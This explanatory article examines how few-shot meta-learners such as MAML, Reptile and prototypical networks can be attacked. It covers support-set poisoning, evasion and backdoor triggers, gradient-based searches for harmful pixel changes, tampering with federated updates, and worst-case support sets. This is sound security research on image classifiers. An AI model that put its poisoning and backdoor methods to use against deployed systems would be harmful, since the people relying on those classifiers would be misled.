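# Fast adaptation and attack: how robust meta-learning is to manipulated training data

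## How a few-shot learner adapts, and how its data can be manipulated

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many small learning problems so that it can later learn a new one from very little data. A conventionally trained image classifier needs hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures of each thing it should recognise. A meta-learner that has practised on thousands of other classification problems may need one picture of each, or five. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1980s, and most of the well-known neural-network methods date from 2016 to 2019. In *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) say it would help in drug discovery, where budgets limit the biological data available, and in classifying rare animals, of which few photographs exist.

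A few-shot learner builds its classifier from a handful of examples, so whoever supplies them has considerable influence over the result. Carelessly chosen examples make the classifier worse, and a hostile supplier may be able to choose how it fails. The possible damage depends on which parts of the system stay fixed and which are computed from the new examples.

### One task in two phases

*On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) works through an image task whose five classes are snail, red pepper, bed, plain and telephone. Suppose a user has five labelled photographs of each class. These 25 images are the support set, and the images the user wants sorted into the five classes are the query set. This is a 5-way 5-shot task; an N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. The meta-learner uses the support set to produce a classifier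 for these five classes only, called the adapted model. Random guessing gets one query in five right, so chance level is 20%, and an accuracy far below that points to systematic error.

The developer first carries out meta-training, using a large labelled collection split by class so that the training classes never reappear in testing. CIFAR-FS, the collection used in the example, has 100 classes: 64 for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test. A program then creates practice tasks. For each one, it draws five of the 64 training classes and takes five images of each as a support set and further images as queries. It adapts to the support set, measures the error on the queries, and adjusts the meta-learner to reduce that error. The 64 classes allow about 7.6 million different groups of five, before counting the choice of images. Each round is called an "episode". *Matching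 Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) based this scheme on the principle that training conditions should match test conditions.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) describes the same procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop fits a model to one support set, and the outer loop adjusts the shared starting point so that future inner loops produce better models.

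Adaptation runs the inner loop once more, after meta-training, on classes that are new to the meta-learner. The developer controlled the meta-training data, but the user supplies the 25 pictures for adaptation and may have found them elsewhere.

### From 25 images to a classifier

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) is the best-known gradient-based method. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written θ. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of labelled images, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. A network that starts from random weights learns little from twenty-five images. In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) took ten such steps from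 random weights and reached only 27.5% accuracy on five-class photograph tasks. Ten steps from MAML's starting point reached 66.5%, on tasks they had picked because MAML did well on them.

The difference lies entirely in the starting point, which MAML learns. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, write one step of adaptation to task i as

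$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{S_i}(\theta)$$

where $S_i$ is the support set and α the step size. Meta-training then updates the starting weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

where $Q_i$ is the query set and β a second step size. The outer rule measures the loss at the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ but changes the original weights θ. To do so it must work out how a change in θ would have altered the result of adaptation, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. On photographs, Finn and colleagues used five adaptation steps in meta-training and ten at test time. They describe the aim as making the loss on new tasks highly sensitive to the weights, so that a small change in the right direction brings a large improvement.

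Second derivatives are expensive. Finn and colleagues found that they could drop them and lose almost nothing (63.15% accuracy without them, 63.11% with them, on 5-way 5-shot photograph tasks) while the network computation ran about a third faster. Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced, goes further in this direction. It samples a task, trains on it for several ordinary steps until the weights have moved from θ to $\tilde\theta$, and shifts the starting point part of the way after them:

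$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta)$$

Reptile saves time and memory because it never differentiates through the adaptation steps (*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, 2020). It also does not need separate support and query sets during meta-training.

With a single training step per task, Reptile amounts to ordinary training on all the tasks pooled together, which can be useless. Nichol and colleagues illustrate this with tasks in which the network must reproduce a sine wave of random height and phase. These waves average to zero everywhere, so a network trained on the pool outputs zero. With two or more steps per task, a Taylor expansion of the update shows an extra term that pushes the weights towards values where gradients from different batches of the same task point the same way. There, a step that improves the fit to some examples also improves the fit to the others,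 which is what generalising from a few examples requires. After Reptile training, the network in the sine-wave experiment could recover a whole wave from ten points and 32 gradient steps. Reptile adapts to a new task as MAML does, by taking gradient steps from the learned starting point.

Metric-based methods leave the weights alone at this stage. They rely on a feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a vector, and meta-training shapes it so that images of the same class land close together. In prototypical networks, by Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, the support images of each class k collapse into one average, the prototype:

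$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x \in S_k} f(x)$$

Here f is the feature extractor and $S_k$ holds the five support images of class k. The adapted model for the example task consists of f, which does not change after meta-training, and five prototypes, one for telephones, one for beds, and so on. It assigns a query x to the class with the nearest prototype, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-\|f(x) - c_k\|^2)$. Snell and colleagues point out that, with squared distance, this rule is equivalent to a linear classifier on f(x) whose weights for class k are $2c_k$, so all the complex processing happens in f.

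Matching networks, the method of Vinyals and colleagues, compare a query with each of the 25 support images rather than with class averages. They weight each image by its similarity to the query, add up the weights for each label, and predict the label with the largest total. With one image per class and the same distance measure, matching and prototypical networks are equivalent.

R2-D2 and MetaOptNet also keep the feature extractor fixed, but they fit a new last layer to each task. R2-D2, from Bertinetto and colleagues, uses ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression has an exact solution, and computing it for 25 images requires inverting only a 25-by-25 matrix. MetaOptNet, from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019), fits a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate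 classes by a wide margin. This fitting problem has a single best solution, which does not depend on the steps the solver takes to reach it.

SNAIL (simple neural attentive learner) treats the task as a sequence. It reads the 25 labelled support images one after another, then an unlabelled query, and outputs the query's label. It uses convolutions over the sequence and attention, a mechanism for picking out relevant earlier items. It adapts without changing its weights or doing any separate fitting; as Xu and colleagues put it, the support data act as the parameters of the adapted model.

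These methods are fast. Bertinetto and colleagues timed small networks on 5-way 1-shot tasks using a single graphics card of the period. Their figures work out to roughly 2 milliseconds per task for prototypical networks, 6 for R2-D2 and 40 for MAML.

### The benchmarks

Three image collections recur in the experiments. The accuracies below are those that Bertinetto and colleagues compiled for 5-way 5-shot tasks.

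| | Omniglot | mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Handwritten characters from 50 alphabets | Colour photographs | Colour photographs |
| Classes | 1,623 | 100 | 100 |
| Images per class | 20 | 600 | 600 |
| Usual image size in pixels | 28 × 28 | 84 × 84 | 32 × 32 |
| MAML | 99.9% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Prototypical networks | 99.5% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| R2-D2 | 99.7% | 68.4% | 79.4% |

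Omniglot is the oldest of these datasets. Vinyals and colleagues made mini-ImageNet in 2016 because experiments on the full ImageNet collection took too much computing. By 2018, Bertinetto and colleagues considered Omniglot "too simple" for current methods and mini-ImageNet slow to train on, so they built CIFAR-FS as a compromise. Because Omniglot is easy, a learner can withstand attacks on it that would succeed on harder data, so the photograph collections, mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, are better tests of robustness.

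Small gaps between methods in the table are unreliable because the experimental setups differ. R2-D2's figures come from a wider network than the other two used, and with 64 filters per layer its mini-ImageNet accuracy falls to 65.4%, level with prototypical networks. Papers also split mini-ImageNet's classes differently. Most use 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, but Finn and colleagues report 64, 12 and 24.

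These benchmarks all date from before 2020. Few-shot systems now usually start from a large model pretrained on broad data without few-shot episodes. *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques* (Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn, 2023) examines one reason for this change. MAML and Reptile often do better when new tasks resemble the training tasks. When the tasks differ, a conventionally pretrained network with only its last layer refitted can outperform them, which the paper attributes to the network's more varied features. Robustness experiments on MAML and its contemporaries are therefore good evidence of the ways fast adaptation can fail, but weaker evidence of how often current systems fail.

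### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

An attacker who can reach some of the 25 photographs before the user hands them over might alter two of the telephone pictures. The labels are still correct and the pictures still look like telephones, but the adapted model misclassifies new, unaltered photographs. Manipulating the data that a model learns from is called poisoning. Xu and colleagues showed that a few altered support images can be enough to ruin a task. The attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, or to make the model fail on one class, such as beds, without affecting the others. Swapping labels and adding unsuitable pictures are also forms of poisoning. So is tampering with the developer's collection before meta-training, which could in principle damage every later task.

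In evasion, the attacker manipulates an input during classification and leaves the learned model unchanged. For example, all 25 support images are clean and the adapted model is sound, but the attacker alters one query photograph of a bed so that the model labels it a telephone. The model still labels the next bed correctly. Goldblum and colleagues test this kind of attack, and accuracy under it does not measure resistance to poisoning. The distinction between evasion and poisoning is slightly less clear in some set-ups. Nichol and colleagues note that MAML's published results come from classifying all of a task's queries together, with a normalisation step that passes information between them. An altered query could then, in principle, affect how the model classifies the other queries.

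A backdoor has elements of both. The attacker plants a flaw that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs and behave normally otherwise. In the example, the attacker might paste a small yellow square onto several pictures labelled "bed" so that the model learns to associate the square with beds. If this works, the model later labels any photograph with a yellow square as a bed. It still labels other photographs correctly, so a user who checks it on ordinary queries sees nothing wrong.

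Clean accuracy is accuracy without an attack. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack, and it means little unless the attack's limits are reported with it. Papers also use "adversarial training data" to mean manipulated training data, whereas "adversarial training" is a defence in which the developer trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them.

### Searching for a harmful change

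Researchers limit the attack to changes that are hard to see, because an attacker who could replace a picture of a telephone with a blank square would succeed easily but a user would notice. The usual limit for photographs is 8/255 per pixel. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 21,168 numbers in a mini-ImageNet picture, and many tiny changes that all push the network's output the same way can add up to a large change in that output.

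For Omniglot, Xu and colleagues allow a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times as much as for photographs, because they consider the change still unnoticeable in a simple line drawing. Their results on Omniglot and on photographs therefore involve attackers of quite different strength. When the target is a support set, they also limit how many images the attacker may alter.

Within such limits, the standard way to find a harmful change is projected gradient descent. It turns the ordinary training procedure around: the weights stay fixed, the pixels move, and the aim is to raise the loss. In the version that Goldblum and colleagues use, the attack starts from a random change δ within the limit. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves every value by a fixed amount γ in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any value that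 has strayed past the limit:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x + \delta, y))\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label and ε the limit on the perturbation. The attack repeats its step many times. With a limit of 8/255, 20 steps of 2/255 are enough to cross the whole permitted range more than twice, so the attack can reverse an early move that turns out badly. The search isn't guaranteed to find a successful perturbation when one exists, so a model that resists this attack might still fail against a better one.

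Computing the gradient requires knowing the network's weights, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that the altered images also work against the real target.

In an evasion attack, the loss depends directly on the altered query. In a poisoning attack, an altered support image affects the loss only through the model that the meta-learner builds from it. At every step of the search, Xu and colleagues therefore rerun the adaptation on the altered support set, measure the resulting model's loss, and trace the gradient back through the adaptation to the pixels. For prototypical networks and SNAIL, this takes only first derivatives. For MAML, the calculation runs back through each adaptation step and needs higher derivatives, which standard deep-learning software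 can compute. MAML's own meta-training already differentiates through those steps to find better starting weights, and the attacker uses the same method to make the support images more harmful.

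## What it means for fast adaptation to widen the attack surface

The support set is only one of the places where an attacker can interfere with a meta-learner. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data from it. Extracting data, such as private photographs from a trained model, is a privacy problem, while manipulation concerns the points where an attacker can change what the system learns or how it answers.

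A point belongs to the attack surface if an attacker can try something there, even if the attempt fails. The support set is therefore part of the attack surface whenever outsiders can contribute to it. NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. Here, vulnerability depends on how badly the adapted model fails when outsiders contribute altered images. In its framework for managing AI risk, NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under varied circumstances. Two meta-learners with the same entry points can differ greatly in robustness.

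Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, draw a similar distinction for ordinary software. A large attack surface doesn't imply many vulnerabilities, but it lets an attacker exploit the existing ones with less effort and more damage. Their measure weights each entry point by the ratio of possible damage to required effort, so a function that runs with full administrator rights counts for more than one with ordinary rights. "Widening" the surface can therefore mean adding entry points or making the existing ones more rewarding to attack.

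### The four entry points

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, divide poisoning into four categories: backdoor poisoning; availability poisoning, which lowers overall performance; targeted poisoning, which changes the predictions for a few chosen inputs; and model poisoning, which alters the model itself, usually its weights. The taxonomy places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. This division fits few-shot learners badly because they keep learning after release. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, stress that their poisoning attack takes place after meta-training.

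An attacker can reach a meta-learner through its meta-training data, its shared weights, its support sets and its query inputs.

People who contribute or label images can tamper with the meta-training data before release, and so can the owner of a website from which the developer collects pictures. Vassilev and colleagues report that even an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. A company that meta-trains a face recogniser on public photographs runs this risk. But the attacker has to act long before anyone uses the product, and may not know whose faces it will have to recognise.

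Anyone who uses weights trained by someone else, such as a downloaded starting point or feature extractor, depends on whoever made and hosted the file. Federated training gives more people a chance to tamper with the weights. Suppose ten hospitals jointly train a meta-learner to recognise rare conditions from a few scans, without pooling patient records. With Reptile, each hospital could train on its own tasks and send a server only the resulting change in weights, $\tilde\theta - \theta$, for the server to average. An attacker inside one hospital's network could send a harmful change in every round, and the other nine would never see the scans behind it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, lowering a federated model's overall accuracy usually requires controlling a large percentage of the participants. An attacker who only wants errors on a few inputs can work through one compromised participant,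 by replacing or amplifying its update.

An attacker can tamper with the support set after the model is released, and again with every new task. In *FCert*, Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) consider a user who downloads a few images of each class from the internet. An attacker need only publish pictures that the user is likely to pick. Face recognition gives attackers another route, because each person who enrols is in effect a new class, and the enrolment photographs are its support images. NIST (2025) describes how a morphed photograph, which blends two faces, can let two people use one passport if the system accepts photos that users submit themselves.

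Enrolment can also continue for years, because some systems keep adding recent images to a user's stored template to keep up with changes in the face. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes an attack in which an impostor uses these updates to insert manipulated samples into the template, so that the system then accepts the impostor's own face as the user's. The attack succeeded against state-of-the-art recognisers even when the impostor did not know the victim's template. Such recognisers need not be meta-learners, but like prototypical networks, they compare a new image with a few stored examples.

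Anyone who can show a system an input can tamper with its queries for as long as it runs. For a face recogniser, that includes everyone who walks up to the camera. Vassilev and colleagues mention cases in which wearing glasses led high-security systems to misidentify people. A backdoor attack uses both the training data and the queries, and researchers have carried one out against face recognisers, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

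### The argument and its weak points

Xu and colleagues raised the concern for safety-critical uses such as face identification and robots that learn by imitation. The full argument has four premises:

1. Adaptation adds an entry point, the support set, that stays open after deployment.
2. The support set is small, so each example carries much weight.
3. Later tasks reuse the experience gained in meta-training, so a manipulation of that experience reaches them too.
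4. Ordinary safeguards do not remove the danger.

In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the support set adds entry points, examples with heavy influence and reused experience raise the possible damage, and weak safeguards keep the attacker's effort low. Fast adaptation lowers that effort further, because the search for harmful pixel changes reruns the adaptation at every step. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps. A search of that length may take seconds or minutes against a learner that adapts in milliseconds, but it would take more than three months against a network that takes a day to train, so the attacker would need a shortcut.

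Attackers have already exploited systems that learn after release. Vassilev and colleagues list three cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016; Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to mislead with millions of emails; and the malware service VirusTotal, to which someone submitted many near-copies of a ransomware program. None of these was a few-shot learner, but all learned from material that outsiders supplied, and outsiders may also supply a support set. The attacker needs access to that set, though, and has none if the owner takes all 25 photographs personally. NIST considers that trusted photo capture significantly reduces the threat of morphing in face images. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may have no access when the examples are few and come from a trusted source.

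A single example carries more weight in fast adaptation partly because there are so few examples. One photograph in a class of five supplies a fifth of the prototype, while in a class of 600 it would supply a six-hundredth. Xu and colleagues argue that a few poisoned images can hardly affect a deep network trained on a large dataset over many passes, whereas a meta-learner sees few images and takes few steps. But the examples also have less influence on what is learned in meta-learning, because most of the knowledge is already in the starting weights or the feature extractor. A learner with strong prior knowledge could in principle give little weight to an odd example.

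Reusing experience could spread a flaw, because every adapted model starts from the same weights or relies on the same feature extractor. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors built to survive when a user retrains a model's last few layers on clean data. Adaptation might still erase the flaw, because a new task has classes that the attacker did not foresee and MAML can change all of its weights. Most backdoors in federated training also fade unless the compromised participants keep taking part. The premise about reused experience doesn't cover a poisoned support set, which changes the adapted model but not the meta-learner.

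Safeguards for large datasets include removing outliers, dropping any example that lowers accuracy when added, and monitoring overall accuracy for a drop. Measuring accuracy requires labelled test images, which someone with 25 photographs may not have to spare. Checking by eye is also unreliable, since Wang and colleagues found it very hard to spot a poisoned image when its label is correct. A small support set may still help the defender in some ways. Vassilev and colleagues note that filters for backdoored data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it, and two altered pictures out of five make up 40% of a class. A user can also retake 25 photographs in an afternoon, which would be impossible with a dataset of a million.

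### The choice of comparison

Calling an attack surface wider requires comparing it with another. Manadhata and Wing restrict their measure to similar systems, meaning versions of one program or different programs that do the same job. The work they built on ranked seven versions of Windows and found a smaller surface in Windows 2000 than in Windows NT, which matched the two versions' reputations. The task with 25 photographs has three plausible alternatives to a meta-learner, each with a different set of entry points.

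| | Data before release | Weights from others | New examples after release | Query inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | Yes | If someone else trained it | No | Yes |
| Network trained from scratch on the 25 images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrained network fine-tuned on the 25 images | Yes | If someone else trained it | Yes | Yes |
| Meta-learner | Yes | If someone else trained it | Yes | Yes |

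A meta-learner has one more entry point than a fixed classifier, which supports the claim that adaptation widens the attack surface, but the two systems do different jobs. A fixed classifier that knows only cats and dogs cannot learn to recognize telephones unless its owner retrains it, and retraining exposes it to new data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain the software on the plant's own readings to keep up with gradual changes, and an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the software later misses a real attack. Both a meta-learner and a classifier that is retrained now and then are exposed to new data, but the meta-learner is exposed more often.

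A network trained from scratch on the 25 images and a meta-learner both depend on those images, but the meta-learner also depends on the earlier data and, often, on someone else's weights. Their robustness is hard to compare because the network trained from scratch barely works. After ten steps in Xu and colleagues' experiment, its accuracy was only 7.5 points above chance, compared with 46.5 for MAML. An attack that pushed both down to chance could make MAML look more fragile only because it had more accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues did not attack the networks that started from random weights, and ten steps are too few to show how well longer training would do.

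Ordinary fine-tuning gives an attacker every entry point that a meta-learner does. Wang and colleagues illustrate how one altered support image can shift the boundary of a linear classifier built on a pretrained feature extractor, so that it labels a dog as a cat. An attacker can make such an image by slightly adjusting a picture of a cat until the extractor gives it almost the same vector as a particular photograph of a dog. The classifier then learns to label that region of feature space "cat". Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Koh and Liang, who altered one random training image and flipped a pretrained network's prediction on a chosen test image 57% of the time. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) assumes the same kind of attacker for newer systems, one who knows the data and the model and can change the content or label of a limited number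 of support samples at will.

Meta-learning therefore adds no entry point compared with fine-tuning. It could still be the worse choice if meta-training makes the adapted model react more strongly to each example, but that would make the model more vulnerable without widening the attack surface. The comparison with fine-tuning matters most to someone choosing a method now, since few-shot systems usually start from a large pretrained model.

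### Spread within a task, across tasks and across models

Writers on this subject often say that an attack on a meta-learner "spreads", and they can mean three things.

Within a task, one poisoned support set affects every later prediction the adapted model makes, and there may be thousands. Oldewage and colleagues built their attacks using one set of queries and tested them on up to 50 other sets per task, and the attacks remained highly effective. The damage ends when the user discards the adapted model and starts again with clean examples.

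One poisoned meta-learner could affect every model adapted from it. In the hospital example, a flaw in the shared weights might reach all ten hospitals and each new condition they teach the system, even if every later support set is clean. For this to work, the attacker has to alter the meta-training data or the weights, and the flaw has to survive adaptation.

One crafted support set might also work against many different meta-learners, which is called transfer. Transfer can fail even when the attack spreads within a task. In one of Oldewage and colleagues' experiments, with half of the support images altered, the attack cut accuracy from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model they had built it for. On a model of the same type with a different feature extractor, accuracy fell only from 40.1% to 28.9%. An attacker who posts poisoned images on the web faces another obstacle, because each user will combine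 them with clean images the attacker did not choose, and Oldewage and colleagues suspect that a poisoned image's effect depends on the other images in its support set.

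## How far a few examples can move the adapted model

Support sets are a concern partly because each example in them can strongly affect the adapted model. In a prototypical network, a prototype is the average of K vectors, so moving one vector by a distance d moves the prototype by d/K in the same direction.

### Moving a class average

Suppose the feature extractor turns each image into a single number, and all K examples of class A lie at 0 and all K examples of class B at 4. A query goes to the nearer prototype, so the boundary is halfway between the prototypes, at 2. If an attacker moves one example of A up by d, A's prototype moves to d/K and the boundary moves to 2 + d/(2K). Shifting the boundary by 1 therefore means moving the example by 2K.

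| Examples per class | Displacement of one example that shifts the boundary by 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 500 | 1,000 |

With one example per class, the altered image has to land at 2, halfway to class B. With five examples, it has to land at 10, far beyond class B, and with five hundred, at 1,000. The model then assigns every query between 2 and 3 to class A, even though they are closer to B's original examples than to A's.

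The average itself sets no limit on this. Whatever shift the attacker wants, a displacement K times as large will produce it, and the other K − 1 examples can't prevent it however closely they agree. If five examples lie at 0 and one of them moves to 1,000, the average moves to 200. The median, which is the middle value, stays at 0. (Trimmed averages, which leave out the most extreme values, give similar protection.)

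Outliers can also occur without an attacker. *HAAF*, a 2026 paper on finding abnormal tissue in microscope images, reports that a rival method got worse on one dataset as its support set grew, falling to 76% accuracy with 16 examples per class. *HAAF* attributes the decline to borderline cases that enter a larger support set and distort a simple average. The accuracies alone can't confirm that explanation, but it is possible because a larger set can contain more atypical examples, even though each one has less weight in the average.

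The feature extractor limits how far an example can go, and some systems add another limit. *ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark for recognising marine molluscs, scales every vector to length 1 before averaging. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so replacing one of K examples moves the average by at most 2/K, which is 0.4 with five examples and 0.1 with twenty. The benchmark then rescales the average to length 1, which can magnify a change in direction if the vectors point in different directions and their average is short. With a single example per class, scaling gives little protection because that example is the prototype.

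Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the effect of moving a prototype then depends on the query. If the prototype c moves by δ, the squared distance from a query x becomes

$$\|x-c-\delta\|^2 = \|x-c\|^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot(x-c) + \|\delta\|^2$$

The middle term is large for queries that lie far from the prototype in the direction of the shift, so the boundary can tilt as well as slide. However, only comparisons with class A change. In the task with snails, peppers, beds and telephones, an altered telephone picture can move queries into or out of the telephone class, but it can't change whether a query is closer to "bed" or to "snail".

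### One gradient step

MAML gives no such guarantee. Written out over n support images, its adaptation step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_j,y_j;\theta)$$

If the attacker replaces the first image $x_1$ with $\tilde x_1$, the adapted weights change by

$$\tilde\theta' - \theta' = -\frac{\alpha}{n}\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tilde x_1,y_1;\theta) - \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_1,y_1;\theta)\Big]$$

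The factor 1/n plays the part that 1/K plays in a class average. The bracket contains one entry for every weight in the network, and a small network with two layers is enough to show why most of those entries change. Let the first layer compute h = φ(Ux), where U is a matrix of weights and φ a simple nonlinear function, and let the second layer turn h into one score per class, Vh. Write e for the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The chain rule gives

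$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial V} = e\,h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial U} = \big(V^{\top}e \odot \varphi'(Ux)\big)\,x^{\top}$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The image x affects h, e and φ′(Ux), and it also appears on its own at the end of the second formula. Altering the image therefore alters the update to every entry of both matrices, apart from entries where some factor happens to be zero. All five classes share U, so one altered telephone picture can change how the adapted model tells beds from snails.

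A change in the weights does not necessarily do harm. To a first approximation, a query's loss changes by $\nabla L_q(\theta')\cdot(\tilde\theta'-\theta')$, so the attacker needs an image that shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss on queries. Later steps complicate this because the weights already differ after the first step, so the untouched images produce different gradients too.

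The examples also don't count equally, unlike in an average. The gradient is proportional to the error e, so an image that the model already classifies well hardly moves the weights, and one that it gets wrong moves them more. Each entry of e lies between −1 and 1, which limits its contribution, but e is multiplied by h and x, which the loss function doesn't limit.

Although R2-D2 and MetaOptNet refit only the last layer, a different choice of examples can still give a very different classifier. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the feature vectors in their version of MetaOptNet have 2,560 dimensions, while a one-shot task with five classes supplies only five points. A great many linear classifiers fit five points in such a space.

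### Choosing among real photographs

While these calculations show the effect one example could have, Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect examples have in practice. They used unaltered, correctly labelled benchmark photographs and varied only which ones the meta-learner adapted to.

For each task, they used 200 of each class's 600 images as queries and the other 400 as candidates for the support set. A one-shot task with five classes then has 400⁵ possible support sets, or about ten trillion, so they used a greedy search. The search starts with one random image from each class. It tries all 400 candidates for the first class while holding the other four images fixed, adapts the model to each resulting support set, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest accuracy on the queries. It then does the same for the next class. Three passes through the classes take about 6,000 adaptations.

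On one CIFAR-FS task with MetaOptNet, the first snail picture tried gave an accuracy of 73.5%. The worst snail picture gave 53.8%, and adding the worst red pepper picture lowered accuracy to 37%. By the end of the first pass, with all five images chosen, accuracy was 2.9%.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the search on 500 tasks with one example per class, 100 with five and 100 with ten. They also ran it in reverse to find the best support sets. The table gives mean accuracies on CIFAR-FS, in percent, for the worst, average (random) and best support sets, in that order. Meta-Curvature is a variant of MAML.

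| | 1 example per class | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.9 / 56.5 / 80.0 | 13.9 / 70.5 / 85.2 | 26.3 / 70.9 / 85.8 |
| Meta-Curvature | 4.7 / 47.8 / 69.8 | 9.3 / 70.2 / 85.2 | 17.0 / 70.6 / 87.8 |
| Prototypical networks | 5.1 / 63.8 / 84.9 | 18.3 / 80.1 / 90.4 | 27.3 / 83.0 / 91.4 |
| R2-D2 | 6.1 / 68.9 / 86.6 | 14.7 / 82.3 / 92.3 | 29.3 / 85.7 / 93.4 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 5.2 / 71.2 / 87.4 | 16.8 / 84.2 / 93.2 | 32.1 / 86.8 / 93.9 |
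| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 5.3 / 70.8 / 87.7 | 14.9 / 84.0 / 93.4 | 22.2 / 87.1 / 93.6 |

Accuracies near 5%, far below the 20% expected from random guessing, mean that the adapted models have learned something systematically wrong. With one example per class, all six methods fail about equally badly, even those whose average accuracies differ by more than 20 points. Ten examples per class raise the worst-case accuracy to between 17 and 32%, still far below the 71 to 87% these models normally reach. On FC100, a harder collection whose test classes have less in common with its training classes, the worst accuracies with ten examples per class were only 8 to 12%.

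The true worst-case accuracy may be even lower, because a greedy search can get stuck. In a check on five tasks with ten examples per class, accuracy changed little after three passes. The search also measured accuracy on the same queries that guided it, which exaggerates the damage somewhat. With 1,000 queries per task, this exaggeration should be a few points, while every gap between average and worst accuracy in the table is more than 40 points.

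Bad photographs alone probably do not explain the search's results. Agarwal and colleagues looked at the selected images and found few that were obviously odd. In one set, a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a grey picture labelled "plain" seemed questionable, but the snail and the bed looked normal. The ten-shot results also count against this explanation, since a few odd images would have less effect when each class has ten. On a CIFAR-FS task, once the search had fixed the images for two classes, none of the 400 candidates for the third class brought accuracy back to 50%.

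Another of their arguments is weaker. One search evaluated 3,991 different support sets, and 3,335 of them gave less than 50% accuracy. This shows that there are many bad sets, but not how common they are among all support sets, because the search was looking for bad sets and spent most of its time evaluating them.

### How often a random choice goes wrong

A search for bad support sets can't show how likely one is to be picked at random. In *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) looked at 500 random one-shot tasks on mini-ImageNet. One of the stronger methods of the time averaged 69% accuracy, with a worst result of 37.3% and a best result close to 100%. These tasks differed in their classes as well as their support images, so the choice of images accounts for only part of the spread.

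Published results tend to hide this variation. Papers usually report an average with a 95% confidence interval, here from 68.1 to 69.9%, and a reader could easily take that as the range in which a single task will fall. It describes only the uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks as researchers run more tasks. Fu and colleagues recover the standard deviation σ of individual results from the half-width Z of the interval and the number of tasks n:

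$$\sigma = Z\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1.96}$$

Two of the methods compared had confidence intervals with half-widths of 0.18 and 0.79 points, yet their standard deviations were nearly the same, at 9.2 and 9.9 points. One method trailed another by 3.6 points on average but was slightly ahead in the worst case.

These figures give a rough estimate of how rare the sets found by the greedy search are. MAML's one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the searched worst case of 5.9% is 4.7 standard deviations below average. Fu and colleagues found that accuracies roughly follow a normal curve. If the curve held that far out, about one random draw in 600,000 would be as bad, which would still leave millions of such sets among the ten trillion possible. The estimate is crude because the curve may not be normal at the extremes and the standard deviation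 includes differences between tasks. But it does explain how there can be many such sets for a search to find, even though someone drawing at random would almost never get one.

Milder bad luck is more common. *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) describes commercial systems to which customers upload their own few-shot datasets, so some customers get much worse results than others from the same product. A customer whose five pictures happen to be poor ones can get bad results even if the product works well on average.

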